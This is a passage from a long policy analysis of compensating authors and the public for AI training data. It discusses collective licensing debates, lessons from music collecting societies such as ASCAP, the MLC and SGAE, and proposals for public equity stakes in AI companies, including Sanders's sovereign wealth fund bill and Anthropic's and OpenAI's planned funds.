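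The resolution does not bind the Commission, which alone can propose EU legislation. The Commission ran a targeted consultation from 29 September to 3 November 2026, according to its *La Commission sollicite un retour d'information sur les défis*. It asked rightsholders, AI developers, collecting societies, consumer groups and others about the use of protected works in AI, as well as about live-event piracy, payments to musicians and scientific research. It has not yet published a proposal.

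The Commission wants to improve creators' pay and make it easier for developers to access protected works. Open Future argues that these aims conflict, since tighter controls make access harder and broader exceptions leave creators unpaid. Court rulings may complicate the choice further. Besides *Like Company*, the case in which Szpunar gave his opinion, two more Hungarian cases on generative AI are pending at the EU's highest court, according to the Kluwer Copyright Blog's *First Reflections on AG Szpunar's Opinion in Like Company* (2026).

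### Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement

The largest collective payment to authors so far came from a lawsuit. On 20 July 2026 a federal judge in San Francisco gave final approval to Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement over pirated books. It covers more than 482,000 books at about $3,000 each, and authors or publishers have claimed about 91% of them, according to the Associated Press's *Judge approves a $1.5B Anthropic settlement over pirated books* (2026). The judge rejected objections that the payout was too small and the lawyers' fees too high, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic's landmark $1.5 billion copyright settlement with authors wins final court approval* (2026).

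The settlement resembles a collective licence in some ways. A few named authors negotiated one price per book for hundreds of thousands of rightsholders, and nobody had to work out what any book contributed to Claude. But it compensates rightsholders for piracy, not training, because Judge Alsup had already ruled that the training was fair use. He also allowed Anthropic to buy printed books, scan them and keep the files. At $15 for a second-hand copy, the same 482,000 titles would have cost the company about $7 million.

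Anthropic had downloaded about 7 million pirated files, but Samuelson notes that the settlement pays only for books with an ISBN, the publishing trade's standard number, and a copyright registration. Those books account for roughly 7% of the files, though many of the rest were duplicates. Registration mattered because American law generally allows statutory damages, fixed sums that an owner can claim without proving a loss, only for works registered in time. The minimum is usually $750 per work, so a class action over registered books was a serious financial threat to the company.

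The novelist in Nairobi would get nothing if her publisher had never registered her book in the United States, and publishers outside the country often have no reason to register books there. The forum user would get nothing either, since the case was about books. Writers whose books Anthropic had bought had no claim, even if those books were just as useful for training.

Still, the 91% claim rate is good evidence that a collective scheme can find the owners of professionally published books when it has a list of titles and pays enough to make a claim worthwhile. People will fill in a form for $3,000, but far fewer would do it for the $10 that an equal split among everyone with a claim might bring.

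An earlier attempt to create a licence through a settlement failed. After authors and publishers sued Google for scanning library books, they agreed to let Google sell access to any book whose owner didn't opt out. Google would have paid $60 per book and passed 63% of the revenue to a registry for rightsholders. The court rejected the deal and Google later won on fair use, so the authors got neither the payments nor the registry. When the US Copyright Office proposed a collective licence with the same aim, the overwhelming majority of responses were negative.

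### Could licences cover the training data?

Samuelson developed her doubts about collective licensing in a 2026 article in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. *At the boundary* (Ho, Nyarko and colleagues, 2026), which introduces the article, reports that she finds the transaction costs prohibitive. Large publishers may be able to negotiate licences, but individual authors face costs that make collective licensing infeasible without some intervention. Sag (2025) is at least as sceptical in *The False Hope of Content Licensing at Internet Scale*. Gervais and Finlay disagree, as does Stratton (2025) in *Market-Based Licensing for Publishers’ Works Is Feasible. Big Tech Agrees*.

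| Author | Employer or other tie | Position |
|---|---|---|
| Samuelson | Law professor at Berkeley; co-founded Authors Alliance, which promotes wide access to authors' work | Costs would probably swamp the payments |
| Sag | Law professor at Emory University | Licensing cannot supply data on the scale that leading models need |
| Stratton | Former deputy general counsel of the Association of American Publishers, writing in a personal capacity | Licensing professional works is feasible and affordable |
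| Gervais and Finlay | Law professor at Vanderbilt and partner in a law firm; the Copyright Clearance Center, which sells collective licences, published their paper | Voluntary collective licences can work where direct deals are impractical |

People who think licensing is manageable have closer ties to organisations that would earn money from it. That is a reason to check their figures, which are mostly accurate.

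Stratton counts the licences developers would need rather than the works they would use. Books3, a dataset of pirated books that several developers used, held about 190,000 titles, and a licence from a single publisher could cover more than 100,000. The publishers' association has only about 110 members. He calculates that deals with fifteen news groups would cover 10 to 13% of the links in three versions of a web dataset built for training language models. By the end of 2024, the press had reported about fifty licensing deals with developers, and Dow Jones alone had signed agreements with nearly 4,000 news publishers.

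Sag calculates that the *New York Times* would need about 316,000 years to write the 15 trillion tokens on which Meta trained Llama 3. If an average book has 100,000 words, or about 133,000 tokens, all of Books3 comes to 25 billion tokens, less than 0.2% of Llama 3's training data. Even 7 million different books would supply only about 6%. By Stratton's own figures for news, roughly 87 to 90% of the links belong to others.

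These claims are compatible. Stratton sets aside amateur writing on the open web, saying it may need another solution. Sag accepts that large owners can sell licences, but concludes that nobody could train a leading model on licensed and public-domain text alone. A developer could therefore license nearly every novel in print and still depend on unlicensed web pages for most of its training text. That would create a workable market for novelists but leave forum users without one.

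Token counts do understate what books are worth. Stratton cites reporting that AI researchers prize published books and articles above other text because professionals wrote and edited them carefully. A developer may be able to do without any one novel but not without all of them, so novelists who bargain together could charge for something that none of them could sell alone. This is the best economic argument for a collective licence, but it works only if the group can refuse to grant one. Rightsholders who agree on a joint price might also break American antitrust law, and Samuelson thinks they might need an exemption.

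Her other objections are mostly practical. Outside music, America lacks societies with the right to license works on anything like this scale, and often nobody knows who owns a web page. Developers also want the actual files, which publishers have and societies usually lack. Established companies might welcome a duty to buy licences that new competitors could not afford. Gervais and Finlay would answer that one blanket licence saves a small developer from hundreds of separate negotiations. But they concede that societies will need better technology and probably clearer mandates from rightsholders for AI uses.

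The music model also fits language models less well than its supporters suggest. A music society can pay by the play because radio stations can report which songs they played, but a society for language models could not pay by use. Sag expects it to pay the big owners who already have deals and almost no one else, and he compares the arrangement to the sale of indulgences. STIM's licence will test whether tracing works better for music, where a society controls a defined catalogue and the developer agrees to use tracing software from the start.

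Both camps also act with the courts in mind. In deciding fair use, courts consider, among other things, how the use affects the market for the work. In the 1990s a court ruled against the oil company Texaco, whose scientists had photocopied journal articles, partly because the Copyright Clearance Center offered a licence. Stratton argues that developers therefore avoid signing licences, or call them "access" agreements, so that no market seems to exist. Publishers and societies have the opposite incentive, to make the market look bigger than it is. Samuelson points out that courts have resisted circular reasoning about such markets, since an owner's willingness to sell a licence does not prove that anyone needs to buy it.

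Still, she thinks the authors have a point as a matter of fairness, because developers expect enormous profits from models built on their work.

### Who can say yes, and who wants to say no

An author who is willing to license her book for AI training may not own the right to do so. *Governing Copyright Responsibly in the Era of Generative AI* notes that many working authors have transferred their copyright to publishers, labels or studios. The European Writers' Council, which represents 250,000 writers and translators through 53 organisations, says in its *Feedback of the EWC on the DRAFT REPORT on Copyright* (2025) that most authors have never transferred any AI rights. Both may be right, because many contracts predate generative AI and do not mention it. A collecting society that wants to sell a safe licence therefore needs both the author and the publisher to sign, as the CLA's partnership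 with one body for authors and another for publishers suggests.

Many writers may refuse to license their work at any price. The council reports that in its recent surveys more than half of its members claimed the right to refuse any use under any condition. About 15% were ready to license their work if they got full control, transparency, limited uses and substantial payment. The council is campaigning against compulsory licences and shares the surveys only on request, so outsiders cannot easily check who answered or how it worded the questions. Members who claim a right to refuse may also not intend to use it, and the council says its members do not want to prevent others from licensing.

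The two sides also disagree on price. The council considers a five-figure sum the minimum for a single use of one book in generative AI. At €10,000 each, the 482,000 books in the Anthropic settlement would cost €4.8 billion. Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion, or roughly €1.3 billion, under threat of a trial. Even the $5,000 per book that HarperCollins offered is less than half the council's minimum.

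If the council's figures are roughly right, the number of writers included depends largely on the form of the licence. A voluntary licence would start with about 15 of every 100 writers. An extended licence would include nearly 50 if everyone who wanted to refuse opted out, and more if some of them missed the notice or the deadline. A statutory licence would include all 100. The extra 35 or so under an extended licence would be writers who were undecided, and a developer could not tell which of them had agreed and which had never read the notice.

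## What music collecting societies show about sharing out the money

Whether the money comes from levies or licences, a collecting society has to divide it among the many people who might be owed a share. Music societies have done this since the nineteenth century. Authors' societies, which earn most of their income from music, collected a record €15.5 billion worldwide in 2025, according to Schlinger (2026), in *CISAC meldet zum 100. weltweite Rekordeinnahmen bei Tantiemen*. This was up 11.3% from 2024, but about half of the growth came from counting one large American society for the first time. Performers have separate societies, which collected another €1.056 billion, according to their international association, SCAPR (2026). A 1.5% levy on AI might raise €300 million a year in Europe, about 2% of what the authors' societies already collect.

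### Why composers founded ASCAP

American law gave composers a right over public performances of their music in 1897, but for years hardly any of them earned money from it. Composers could not visit every restaurant in New York to hear what the orchestra was playing, nor could restaurant owners write to the composer of every waltz, so the restaurants played the music without paying. Gervais and Finlay explain that when negotiating a licence costs more than the licence is worth, people either use the work without paying or give up on using it.

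In 1914 the popular operetta composer Victor Herbert and a group of colleagues founded the American Society of Composers, Authors and Publishers (ASCAP). It sold a blanket licence, which let a business play any song by any member for one fee. Few businesses wanted one until Herbert sued Shanley's, a Broadway restaurant that argued it charged for food and not for music. The Supreme Court ruled for Herbert in 1917, and Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes wrote, "If music did not pay it would be given up." After that, a restaurant with an orchestra needed a licence, so it had a reason to buy one from ASCAP. American writers have no comparable ruling on the training of generative AI.

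### From a stream to a songwriter

Suppose a songwriter wrote half of a song that Americans streamed in February 2026. Part of what the streaming service owes her goes through the Mechanical Licensing Collective (MLC), the American society added to the worldwide figures in 2025. The MLC runs a statutory licence that lets streaming services copy songs.

The Copyright Royalty Board, a panel of three judges, sets the price. Because of appeals, the board did not settle the rates for 2018 to 2022 until August 2023, so songwriters waited more than five and a half years to learn the final rate for streams from early 2018. In October 2026 Spotify, Apple and other services filed their proposals for 2028 to 2032, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Here's exactly what Amazon, Spotify, Apple and other streaming services want to pay songwriters* (2026).

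Each month, the service reports which recordings its customers played. The MLC then has to match each recording to a song, which is hard because one song may have dozens of recordings, some with misspelt titles. Even after a match, the songwriter gets her half only if she or her publisher has claimed it in the MLC's database. If her co-writer has not claimed his half, the MLC keeps holding that money.

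The MLC's *May 2026 Royalty Distribution Recap* (2026) shows how much of the money from streaming services reaches members. Services reported $77.1 million in royalties for the May payment, which mostly covered streams from February. The MLC matched over 83% of the money to songs. It collected $75.7 million, after leaving out $1.5 million that services owed under their own deals. Within three months, it had paid members $56.5 million, about 75% of what it collected.

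The MLC takes no commission because streaming services pay its running costs through a separate fee, which the U.S. Copyright Office (2026) describes as part of the statutory scheme. Most societies instead deduct their costs from royalties. ASCAP keeps about 10%, and GEMA had a cost ratio of 14.1% in 2025. The Spanish authors' society SGAE deducted 16.57%, according to CISAC's *SGAE distributed 360 million euros among over 97,000 members in 2025*. If the songwriter has a publisher, the publisher also takes its contractual share.

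Broadcasters usually pay a percentage of their revenue. A Spanish tariff for recordings played on television, published in July (Boletín Oficial del Estado, 2026), starts from a general rate of 4.53% and adjusts it for the share of airtime in which a channel plays recordings. If the adjustment is proportional, a channel with €10 million in television revenue that plays recordings for a fifth of its airtime owes about €90,600. This money goes to labels and performers, and the channel pays songwriters under a separate tariff.

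### Three songwriters and one pot

Once a society knows who wrote what, it normally shares the money in proportion to use. If a society collects €10,000 and deducts 15%, it has €8,500 left to share. If three songwriters have a million plays between them, each play earns 0.85 cents.

| Songwriter | Plays | Pro-rata payment | Payment with a €10 minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 900,000 | €7,650.00 | €7,657.66 |
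| Ben | 99,000 | €841.50 | €842.34 |
| Cleo | 1,000 | €8.50 | €0 |

The last column assumes that the society makes no payments under €10 and shares the unpaid money among its other members. Cleo loses everything and Ana gains €7.66, too little for her to notice. A gentler rule would hold Cleo's €8.50 until she had earned enough for a payment. A minimum makes sense because a bank transfer and an enquiry from Cleo could easily cost the society more than €8.50. But under the first rule, a society with 100,000 members like her would move €850,000 to its more successful members. Spotify has used this rule for recordings since 2024, so a track with fewer than 1,000 streams in a year earns nothing and the money goes to other tracks.

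Even without a minimum, pro-rata sharing sends most of the money to a few people, because most listening goes to a few people's music. In Britain in 1994, according to Kretschmer's earlier research on artists' earnings, fewer than a tenth of the songwriters paid by the Performing Right Society received about four fifths of the money. Most members of a music society accept this, at least in principle, because hits earn more by being played more. A collecting society for AI would find it harder to justify such unequal payments without a comparable count of use.

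### The $424 million without owners

Before the MLC began work in 2021, each streaming service had to find the songwriters itself and often failed, so unpaid royalties piled up. American law limited a service's liability for certain past copyright infringements if it handed over this money by February 2021. According to The MLC's *Historical Royalties* (2026), 21 services transferred $424.4 million for streams between 2007 and 2020. Apple and Spotify supplied about three quarters of it. After the Copyright Royalty Board settled the disputed rates, the total fell to $397.3 million.

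By May 2026 the MLC had paid out nearly $236 million, or 59% of the money, according to its *May 2026 Historical Royalties Update* (2026). The MLC's *Looking One Year Ahead Market Share Distributions*, which gives slightly earlier figures, reports that it had matched over $317 million to songs but paid only $229 million, because nobody had claimed the other shares. About $88 million was therefore unpaid even though the MLC had identified the songs.

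Newer streams have also left money unpaid. The MLC's *2025 Annual Royalty Recap* reports that in February 2026 the MLC held $614.9 million from the period since 2021, or 14.6% of everything it had processed. It had not matched $328.2 million of this to a song, and another $260.5 million was for shares that nobody had claimed. Most of the rest was on hold because of disputes and other legal problems. The MLC does match more of the money over time. For the payments it made in 2025, it first matched 85% and later raised that to 90% by running the data again.

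When the owner of money held by the MLC doesn't appear, Congress requires the MLC to keep the money for at least three years and then share it among the owners it can identify, in proportion to their market share. According to the MLC's *Market Share Distributions*, these payments should start in April 2027 with the money still unclaimed from January 2021, which the MLC will divide song by song for each service.

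If Ben in the example above never registered his songs, the society would eventually, after some years, divide his €841.50 between Ana and Cleo in proportion to their plays. Ana would get €840.57 and Cleo 93 cents, although the society had already paid them both for every play. The rule favours whoever already earns the most, which in practice often means large publishers.

Those publishers also have seats on the MLC's board. Songwriters' groups complained that board members could gain from leaving money unmatched, and said that the Copyright Office "did not address the inherent dangers of conflicts of interest", according to Billboard's *Copyright Office Recommends MLC's Distribution of Pre-2021 Unmatched Royalties...*. The groups did win more time. The office recommended waiting at least five years from the opening of the claims portal before distributing the unmatched money, which the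 Songwriters Guild of America's *U.S. COPYRIGHT OFFICE HANDS MUSIC CREATORS A VICTORY* welcomed. The MLC has also made its list of unmatched streams searchable, so a member can look for her own songs before the deadline. This is an improvement on the old system, in which she could not see which streams were unmatched.

### Music for an empty room

Accurate records of use do not prevent fraud. In Spain, some composers who belonged to SGAE supplied background music to television stations, which played it through the night, when hardly anyone was watching, so that both could profit from the royalties SGAE paid. Music Business Worldwide's *Spanish authors’ society SGAE re-admitted to CISAC following reforms* explains that many of the stations had registered as the music's publishers, which entitled them to a share. People in the industry called the scheme *La Rueda* ("the wheel") and believed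 it had cost millions of euros. All the royalties came from the same pot, so every night-time play left less for other songwriters.

In 2017 the authorities raided SGAE's headquarters in Madrid and arrested 18 people, according to an article on the journalism portfolio site torial. The following year the three largest music publishers and peermusic asked to withdraw their catalogues. CISAC gave SGAE a list of reforms in April 2018. SGAE still had not adopted them when CISAC expelled it for one year over discriminatory treatment of rightsholders and unfair sharing of royalties (CISAC, 2019).

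CISAC readmitted SGAE in March 2021, almost two years after expelling it. By then SGAE had held new board elections and adopted a code of conduct on conflicts of interest and a 20% cap on royalties for music that stations broadcast at night. The cap is a crude fix, since a composer whose work people do hear at 3 a.m. loses money too. But nobody can tell from a play count whether a station played a song because somebody wanted to hear it or to collect the fee.

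### What regulators tried

A society that controls most popular songs can charge almost what it likes, but ASCAP reached the limit of that power in 1941. After it demanded a steep increase in fees, radio stations set up a rival society, BMI, and played almost no ASCAP songs for ten months. They often played Stephen Foster's songs, which were out of copyright, and ASCAP settled for far less than it had asked.

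That same year the Justice Department settled antitrust cases against ASCAP and BMI with consent decrees, which a court enforces. ASCAP must license anyone who asks, charge similar businesses similar fees and leave its members free to make their own deals. It must also pay members mainly according to how often their works are performed, using objective surveys. Since 1950 a federal judge in New York has been able to set ASCAP's fees if it and a licensee cannot agree, and BMI has had such a rate court since 1994.

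The decrees' main achievement has been to keep music available during disputes over money. They have worked less well as a way to find the right price. In 2014 one judge set ASCAP's rate for the internet radio service Pandora at 1.85% of revenue, and in 2015 another judge in the same courthouse set BMI's at 2.5%, though the two catalogues were of similar size. When the Justice Department reviewed the decrees in 2019, CISAC asked for "a more nimble regulatory approach" but wanted any change to be gradual. The department closed its review in January 2021 and left the decrees unchanged.

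European reform focused on how societies treat their members. A 2014 EU directive lets rightsholders move their rights to another society, gives members a say over the rules for sharing money, and normally requires payment within nine months of the end of the financial year. Societies must also publish their costs every year. Legrand (2021), a journalist who covers the music business, reports that SGAE's managers and board resisted change for years despite the directive. The big publishers' threat to leave and SGAE's expulsion seem to have changed the society more than the law did, although the right to leave under the directive made the threat more credible.

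American performers have a simpler remedy for intermediaries that keep their money. SoundExchange, a collecting society for recordings, collects statutory royalties from internet and satellite radio. The law gives half to the owner of the recording, usually a label, 45% to the featured performers and 5% to session musicians and backing singers. SoundExchange pays the performers directly, so the label cannot keep their share to recover an advance. A singer who still owes her label money gets €450 out of €1,000 in royalties, whereas under an ordinary recording contract she might get nothing.

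Direct payment would be the easiest of these remedies to copy in an AI levy, because it needs only a fixed split and a payee whom the label or publisher does not control. In music, it covers a limited part of the market. It does not apply to Spotify's on-demand streams, and American AM and FM stations owe nothing for playing recordings.

### Why the societies lasted

SGAE's recovery suggests that a collecting society can survive without much trust. Four years after it rejoined CISAC, it collected €393 million, the most in its history, and paid 97,415 authors and composers, 16.5% more than the year before. The reforms may have won some of them back, but Spanish songwriters who still distrusted SGAE had few other ways to get paid when radio stations played their songs.

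SGAE had also made it harder for competitors to get started. In June 2024 Spain's competition authority, the CNMC (2024), fined it €6.4 million because nearly all broadcasters had to pay what amounted to a flat fee. A station on such a fee saves nothing by playing less of SGAE's music, so a licence from a rival society is an extra cost.

In the United States, songwriters can choose between ASCAP, BMI and smaller societies, which gives them some power to punish bad service. But a radio station needs licences from all of them, because each controls songs that the station wants to play.

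The societies have therefore probably survived more because members had no alternative than because members trusted them. The lack of an alternative would not have been enough without legal backing, as ASCAP's early years show, and the MLC would not exist without an act of Congress. Trust matters most when large members can leave. SGAE faced an emergency when four publishers threatened to leave, but losing a single songwriter would have cost it almost nothing.

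A society can also have legitimacy among its members and very little outside. From 2009 to 2016 GEMA and YouTube could not agree on a fee, and Germans who tried to watch music videos often saw a notice blaming GEMA for the block. A Munich court ruled the notice misleading in 2014, but by then many young Germans knew GEMA mainly as the reason a video would not play. Composers had good reason to support GEMA in holding out for a better price for its members, but the viewers were not members and had no vote on how long the dispute should last.

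A collecting society for AI training data would start in the same position as the music societies. If it treated novelists well, they might come to accept its decisions even when they disliked their own payments. A nurse who uses a chatbot would have no reason to think about the society unless the chatbot became more expensive or disappeared.

### What AI training lacks

A radio station's log can show that it played one song 400 times and another once. An AI developer could list how many times its model processed each text, but most of the counts would be similar, because training goes through most of the data only once or a few times. The counts would reveal almost nothing about which works mattered, and attribution methods cannot yet reliably identify them. There would be no useful measure on which to base a rule like the one in ASCAP's consent decree, which ties payment to performances.

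The society could pay by length instead. If it had $1 billion to divide over 15 trillion tokens of training text, the novelist's 100,000-word book would earn about $9. The forum user's posts would earn about $44 if they came to 500,000 words. A spam site with 100 million words would earn almost $9,000, which would give its owner an incentive to write more. This would repeat *La Rueda* at a fraction of the cost, since the owner could use a chatbot to write the spam.

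AI training data also lacks a register of owners. The MLC has a database of songs, members who want to be paid and a law that supports it, yet a quarter of one month's royalties still went unpaid at the first attempt. Published books have ISBNs, but forum posts have only usernames, many of them linked to email addresses that stopped working years ago. If a collecting society for AI training data used the MLC's rule for unclaimed money, the forum users' share would eventually go to publishers.

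Timing also weakens the bargaining position of a collecting society for AI training data. A radio station needs permission every day, so it keeps renewing its licence, while a developer can go on selling a model it has already trained. Chatbots that fetch articles as they answer are more like radio, because each answer uses the works again.

Jacques and Flynn, in *Protecting Human Creativity in AI-Generated Music*, propose a fund for regional music and the genres that AI threatens most, managed by a national body that British musicians' organisations would run. The fund would not need a record of each use, but its managers would have to choose between, for example, a brass band in Durham and a jazz club in Leeds. A songwriter who disagreed with their choice could not use a play count to prove them wrong.

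## Public shares in AI companies and their profits

A public profit share gives everyone an equal claim, so it doesn't need the record of who wrote what that a collecting society needs before it can pay anyone, and nobody could get more by posting spam. The hard part is acquiring the shares and then turning them into money people can spend.

### How the public could get a stake

Suppose an AI developer has 100 shares, worth $100 billion in total. It makes $2 billion a year in profit and spends it all on data centres, so its shareholders receive no dividend.

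The developer could donate equity by issuing a public fund about 5.3 new shares for every 100 existing ones. The fund would then own 5% of the company. No cash would change hands, but the existing shareholders would bear the cost, because the value of their holding would fall from $100 billion to $95 billion.

A tax paid in shares works the same way but is compulsory. The developer would give the government half of the company by issuing it another 100 shares, leaving the existing shareholders with $50 billion. Senator Sanders told the Senate on 1 June 2026 that he wanted to tax the companies' stock because it was "far more valuable" than their profits, according to Thomson Reuters' *Sanders calls for tax on systemically important AI activity payable in equity*. A share price reflects all the future profit that investors expect, while a profits tax raises nothing until a company earns the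 profit.

A 10% profits tax would take $200 million a year from this developer. The government could pay the money out immediately or save it in a fund and spend only the returns. In an April 2026 policy paper, OpenAI suggested both corporate taxes on AI earnings and a public fund, according to The Decoder.

A fund could also hold a broad stock index, meaning a small piece of hundreds of companies. It would still gain if most of the profit from AI went to the banks and drug companies that use it. But somebody has to pay for the shares. If the US government borrowed $1 trillion at 4% annual interest and the fund paid out 5% annually, $10 billion a year would remain after interest, or about $29 for each of 340 million residents.

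| Instrument | What the fund gets from the imaginary developer | Cash while the developer pays no dividend | Votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Donated 5% stake | $5 billion in shares | None, unless the fund sells shares | Up to 5%, depending on the type of share |
| 50% tax paid in shares | $50 billion in shares | None, unless the fund sells shares | Half |
| 10% profits tax | $200 million a year | $200 million a year | None |
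| Broad index fund | A very small stake | Only dividends from other companies | Too few to matter |

### Sanders's bill

The *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, which Senator Sanders's office published in June 2026, would give the government half of each class of a company's shares, including any class that gives founders extra votes. It would apply to companies that earn more than $200 million a year from AI data centres, AI chips and computers, advanced robotics, or models trained with at least 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Companies with other businesses would have 90 days to split them off. The Next Web's *Bernie Sanders’ AI bill would hand the public half of OpenAI* (2026) points out that this would disrupt Elon Musk's merger of xAI into SpaceX.

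In the bill's findings, Sanders calls AI a public resource that "derives its economic value from humanity's collective intelligence", and accuses a few oligarchs of essentially stealing it. But the tax would also take half of companies that only make chips. In the spring, OpenAI was worth $852 billion, according to Brave New Coin's *OpenAI Calls for New Deal-Scale Policy Overhaul to Prepare America for Superintelligence*, and Anthropic was worth $965 billion before it listed on the stock market. Half their combined value is $909 billion, only 13% of the $7 trillion that Sanders expects. Much of the rest would have to come from chipmakers, data centre owners and the AI divisions of companies such as Google.

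The bill would permanently require a company to give the fund one new share for every share it later issued to investors or employees, although Sanders describes the tax as one-time. Suppose that a company worth $100 billion, half of it owned by the fund, raises $10 billion from new investors. The company is now worth $110 billion, of which the fund still owns half, or $55 billion, and the new investors own $10 billion. That leaves the older private shareholders with $45 billion, $5 billion less than before, so they would have a strong reason to make the company borrow instead.

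In June the bill was "unlikely to become law under Republican control of Congress", according to Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026). It had no cosponsors, Munis (2026) reported in *‘Make AI work for ordinary people’*. David Sacks, President Trump's former AI adviser, called the bill "straight up confiscation of property". Alex Karp, who runs the software company Palantir, thought half was too little and predicted full nationalisation.

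### From shares to cheques

Sanders's promise of $1,000 a year is based on a $7 trillion fund that pays out 5% a year. That comes to $350 billion, or about $1,030 for each of 340 million people.

According to the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act Bill Summary*, the fund "would pay out an annual dividend of 5% of its value", but the bill's text only authorises Congress to appropriate that much. Congress would still have to pass a law to release the money, and could spend it on health care, education or housing rather than cheques.

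The fund also needs cash. The bill does not require it to sell shares, and if it never sold any, it would depend on company dividends. Private shareholders would receive the same dividend per share, so if the fund owned half of each company, the companies would have to pay out $700 billion a year for it to get $350 billion. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Anthropic had a positive cash flow of $3.9 billion in the first half of 2026. If Anthropic generated the same amount in the second half and paid out the full year's cash flow, a fund that owned half of the company would receive $3.9 billion, or about $11 per American. By comparison, a payout of 5% of the value of a half stake in a $1.5 trillion company would be $110 per American.

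Selling shares would cover the difference for a while. If the fund sold 5% of its holdings every year, its stake would fall from 50% to about 30% after ten years, and the public would lose much of its voting power.

When reporters asked what would happen if the companies made no profit, Sanders answered, "We will see what happens". He added that Americans could not lose money on shares they had got for nothing. *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, published by his office, similarly argues that the companies, not the government, would bear any losses. This is true of the Treasury's accounts, but a family that had come to rely on four cheques of $1,030 would suffer if the payments stopped.

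The tax might also reduce the value of the shares it collects. If investors expected government directors to put other goals ahead of profit and the shares lost 30% of their value, the fund would be worth $4.9 trillion and the payment would fall to about $720.

Smaller stakes produce much smaller payments. Anthropic went public in November 2026 at a record valuation of $1.5 trillion, according to *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026). The Trump administration's 30 investments in American companies since January 2025 total $27 billion (Schena, 2026, *16 Nobel laureates just warned AI could displace workers*). The table's payments are based on the assumption that each fund could pay out 5% of its value a year, split equally among all Americans.

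| Stake | Value | Yearly payout | Per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% of the companies under Sanders's bill | $7 trillion | $350 billion | $1,029 |
| 5% of Anthropic at $965 billion | $48.3 billion | $2.4 billion | $7.10 |
| 5% of Anthropic at $1.5 trillion | $75 billion | $3.75 billion | $11.03 |
| 5% of OpenAI at $852 billion | $42.6 billion | $2.1 billion | $6.26 |
| 1% of OpenAI at $852 billion | $8.5 billion | $0.4 billion | $1.25 |
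| Existing federal investments | $27 billion | $1.35 billion | $3.97 |

These figures change with the stock market. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic's shares closed on 20 November at $88.91, 7% above the $83 at which the company had sold them. A 7% rise adds about 77 cents to an $11 payment. A 50% fall would cut Sanders's payment to $515. Such a fall could easily follow a serious AI accident, just when the public had most reason to turn against the technology. Sanders's bill would smooth the payment very little, because it averages the fund's value over a single year.

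A public stake offers some protection against job losses, because it gains value when AI companies do well, which may be when they are replacing the most workers. But it would replace little of a lost wage. Sanders's fund would pay a dispatcher who lost a $45,000 job about 2% of her former wage, and it would pay the same amount to a neighbour who had kept his job.

### OpenAI's fund and its 5% offer

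OpenAI's April paper, *Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age*, calls for a Public Wealth Fund that would give every citizen a stake in growth driven by AI, including people who own no shares. According to Noema's *OpenAI Proposes A ‘Social Contract’ For The Intelligence Age*, the reasoning is that if machines do more of the work, more income will go to whoever "owns the robots", so spreading ownership is a way to keep everyone else from falling behind. This argument does not depend on whose data trained the models, or on whether they learned from people at all.

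The fund could hold a range of assets and pay the returns directly to citizens, according to Pollard and Grantham-Philips (2026) in *Ahead of massive IPOs, AI companies are sketching plans*. It would then depend less than Sanders's fund on how well any one developer does.

In July, The Irish Times' *OpenAI proposes handing Trump administration 5% stake* (2026) reported that OpenAI was in early talks to give the government shares. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Proposes Handing Over Up To 5% Stake To US Government* put the stake at 1% to 5% and reported that OpenAI had been discussing the plan with White House officials for over a year. The shares would start the Public Wealth Fund at no cost to taxpayers. OpenAI has not published terms, so it is unclear whether the government could vote the shares or sell them to buy stakes in other companies.

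Altman also met Sanders in June, at Altman's request, but would not support a 50% stake.

### What Trump wants

Trump suggested a national wealth fund in February 2025, but his administration has made little progress on it. Instead, federal agencies have separately bought stakes in companies in defence, energy, semiconductors and critical minerals, including Intel and U.S. Steel. They made these deals for reasons of national interest. The income goes to the government without any specific purpose, so none of it is reserved for people who have lost work or supplied training data.

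Vice President JD Vance indicated in June that the White House would support extending this approach to AI companies. The White House has not announced how large a stake it wants, and administration officials disagree about how to use it. Munis cites reporting that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick supports a wealth fund, while Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent would put the equity towards Trump Accounts, a savings programme for children. Under Bessent's plan, the nurse would presumably benefit only if she had children.

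### Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund

Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) commits 5% of the company's shares to a fund, subject to stockholder approval. The board may add another 2% each time the company's value rises by 50% above a set baseline. If the baseline were $1.5 trillion and the value reached $2.25 trillion, the stake could grow from 5%, worth $75 billion, to 7%, worth about $158 billion. On 22 November, Pollard still described it as a planned fund.

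Anthropic will wholly own the fund, a limited liability company, although the name suggests a public fund. The public will have no legal claim on the fund's money. Anthropic has said that it might make large donations to charities or pay "specific populations" directly, and gives AI's harm to workers as an example of a problem the fund could address. The fund may not use its Anthropic shares for lobbying or political donations.

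Brian Mittendorf, an accounting professor, told Pollard and Grantham-Philips that an LLC can pay individuals in ways that an ordinary American charity cannot. If the fund used that flexibility to spend $3.75 billion a year on 100,000 people who had lost their jobs to AI, each would get $37,500. The same sum divided among all Americans would give each person $11. But unlike a private foundation, an LLC doesn't have to spend a minimum amount each year, and it has to disclose less. Mittendorf thought the announcement "reflects more of an intention to do things in the future".

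In October Anthropic promised more details of the fund's governance in the coming months. Anthropic's board, which would decide on any additional shares, answers partly to a trust of five people with no financial interest in the company. According to Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*, these trustees can choose a growing part of the board and eventually a majority. Mowshowitz interprets the company's filing to mean that the founders and employees together can still overrule the trust. Neither the trustees nor the founders and employees represent the public as an elected legislature does.

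Anthropic's seven founders have separately promised to give away 80% of their equity, which was worth $112 billion at the offer price. This is 1.5 times the size of the company's planned fund, and each founder will presumably choose where the money goes.

### Who would control the money and the votes

Only Sanders's plan gives a public body detailed voting powers. Seven commissioners would vote the shares and name as many directors as those votes allowed. The president would appoint the commissioners, with the Senate's approval, from lists drawn up by the Senate majority leader and the Speaker of the House. No more than four commissioners could belong to one party, but the minority party would write none of the lists. Its senior committee members would have only a right to be consulted on five of the seven seats.

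| Plan | Main reason for sharing | Who would vote the shares | Who would receive the money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sanders | AI's use of public knowledge | Seven commissioners | Everyone, through cheques or services that Congress chooses |
| OpenAI | Income moving from workers to owners | Not settled | Every citizen |
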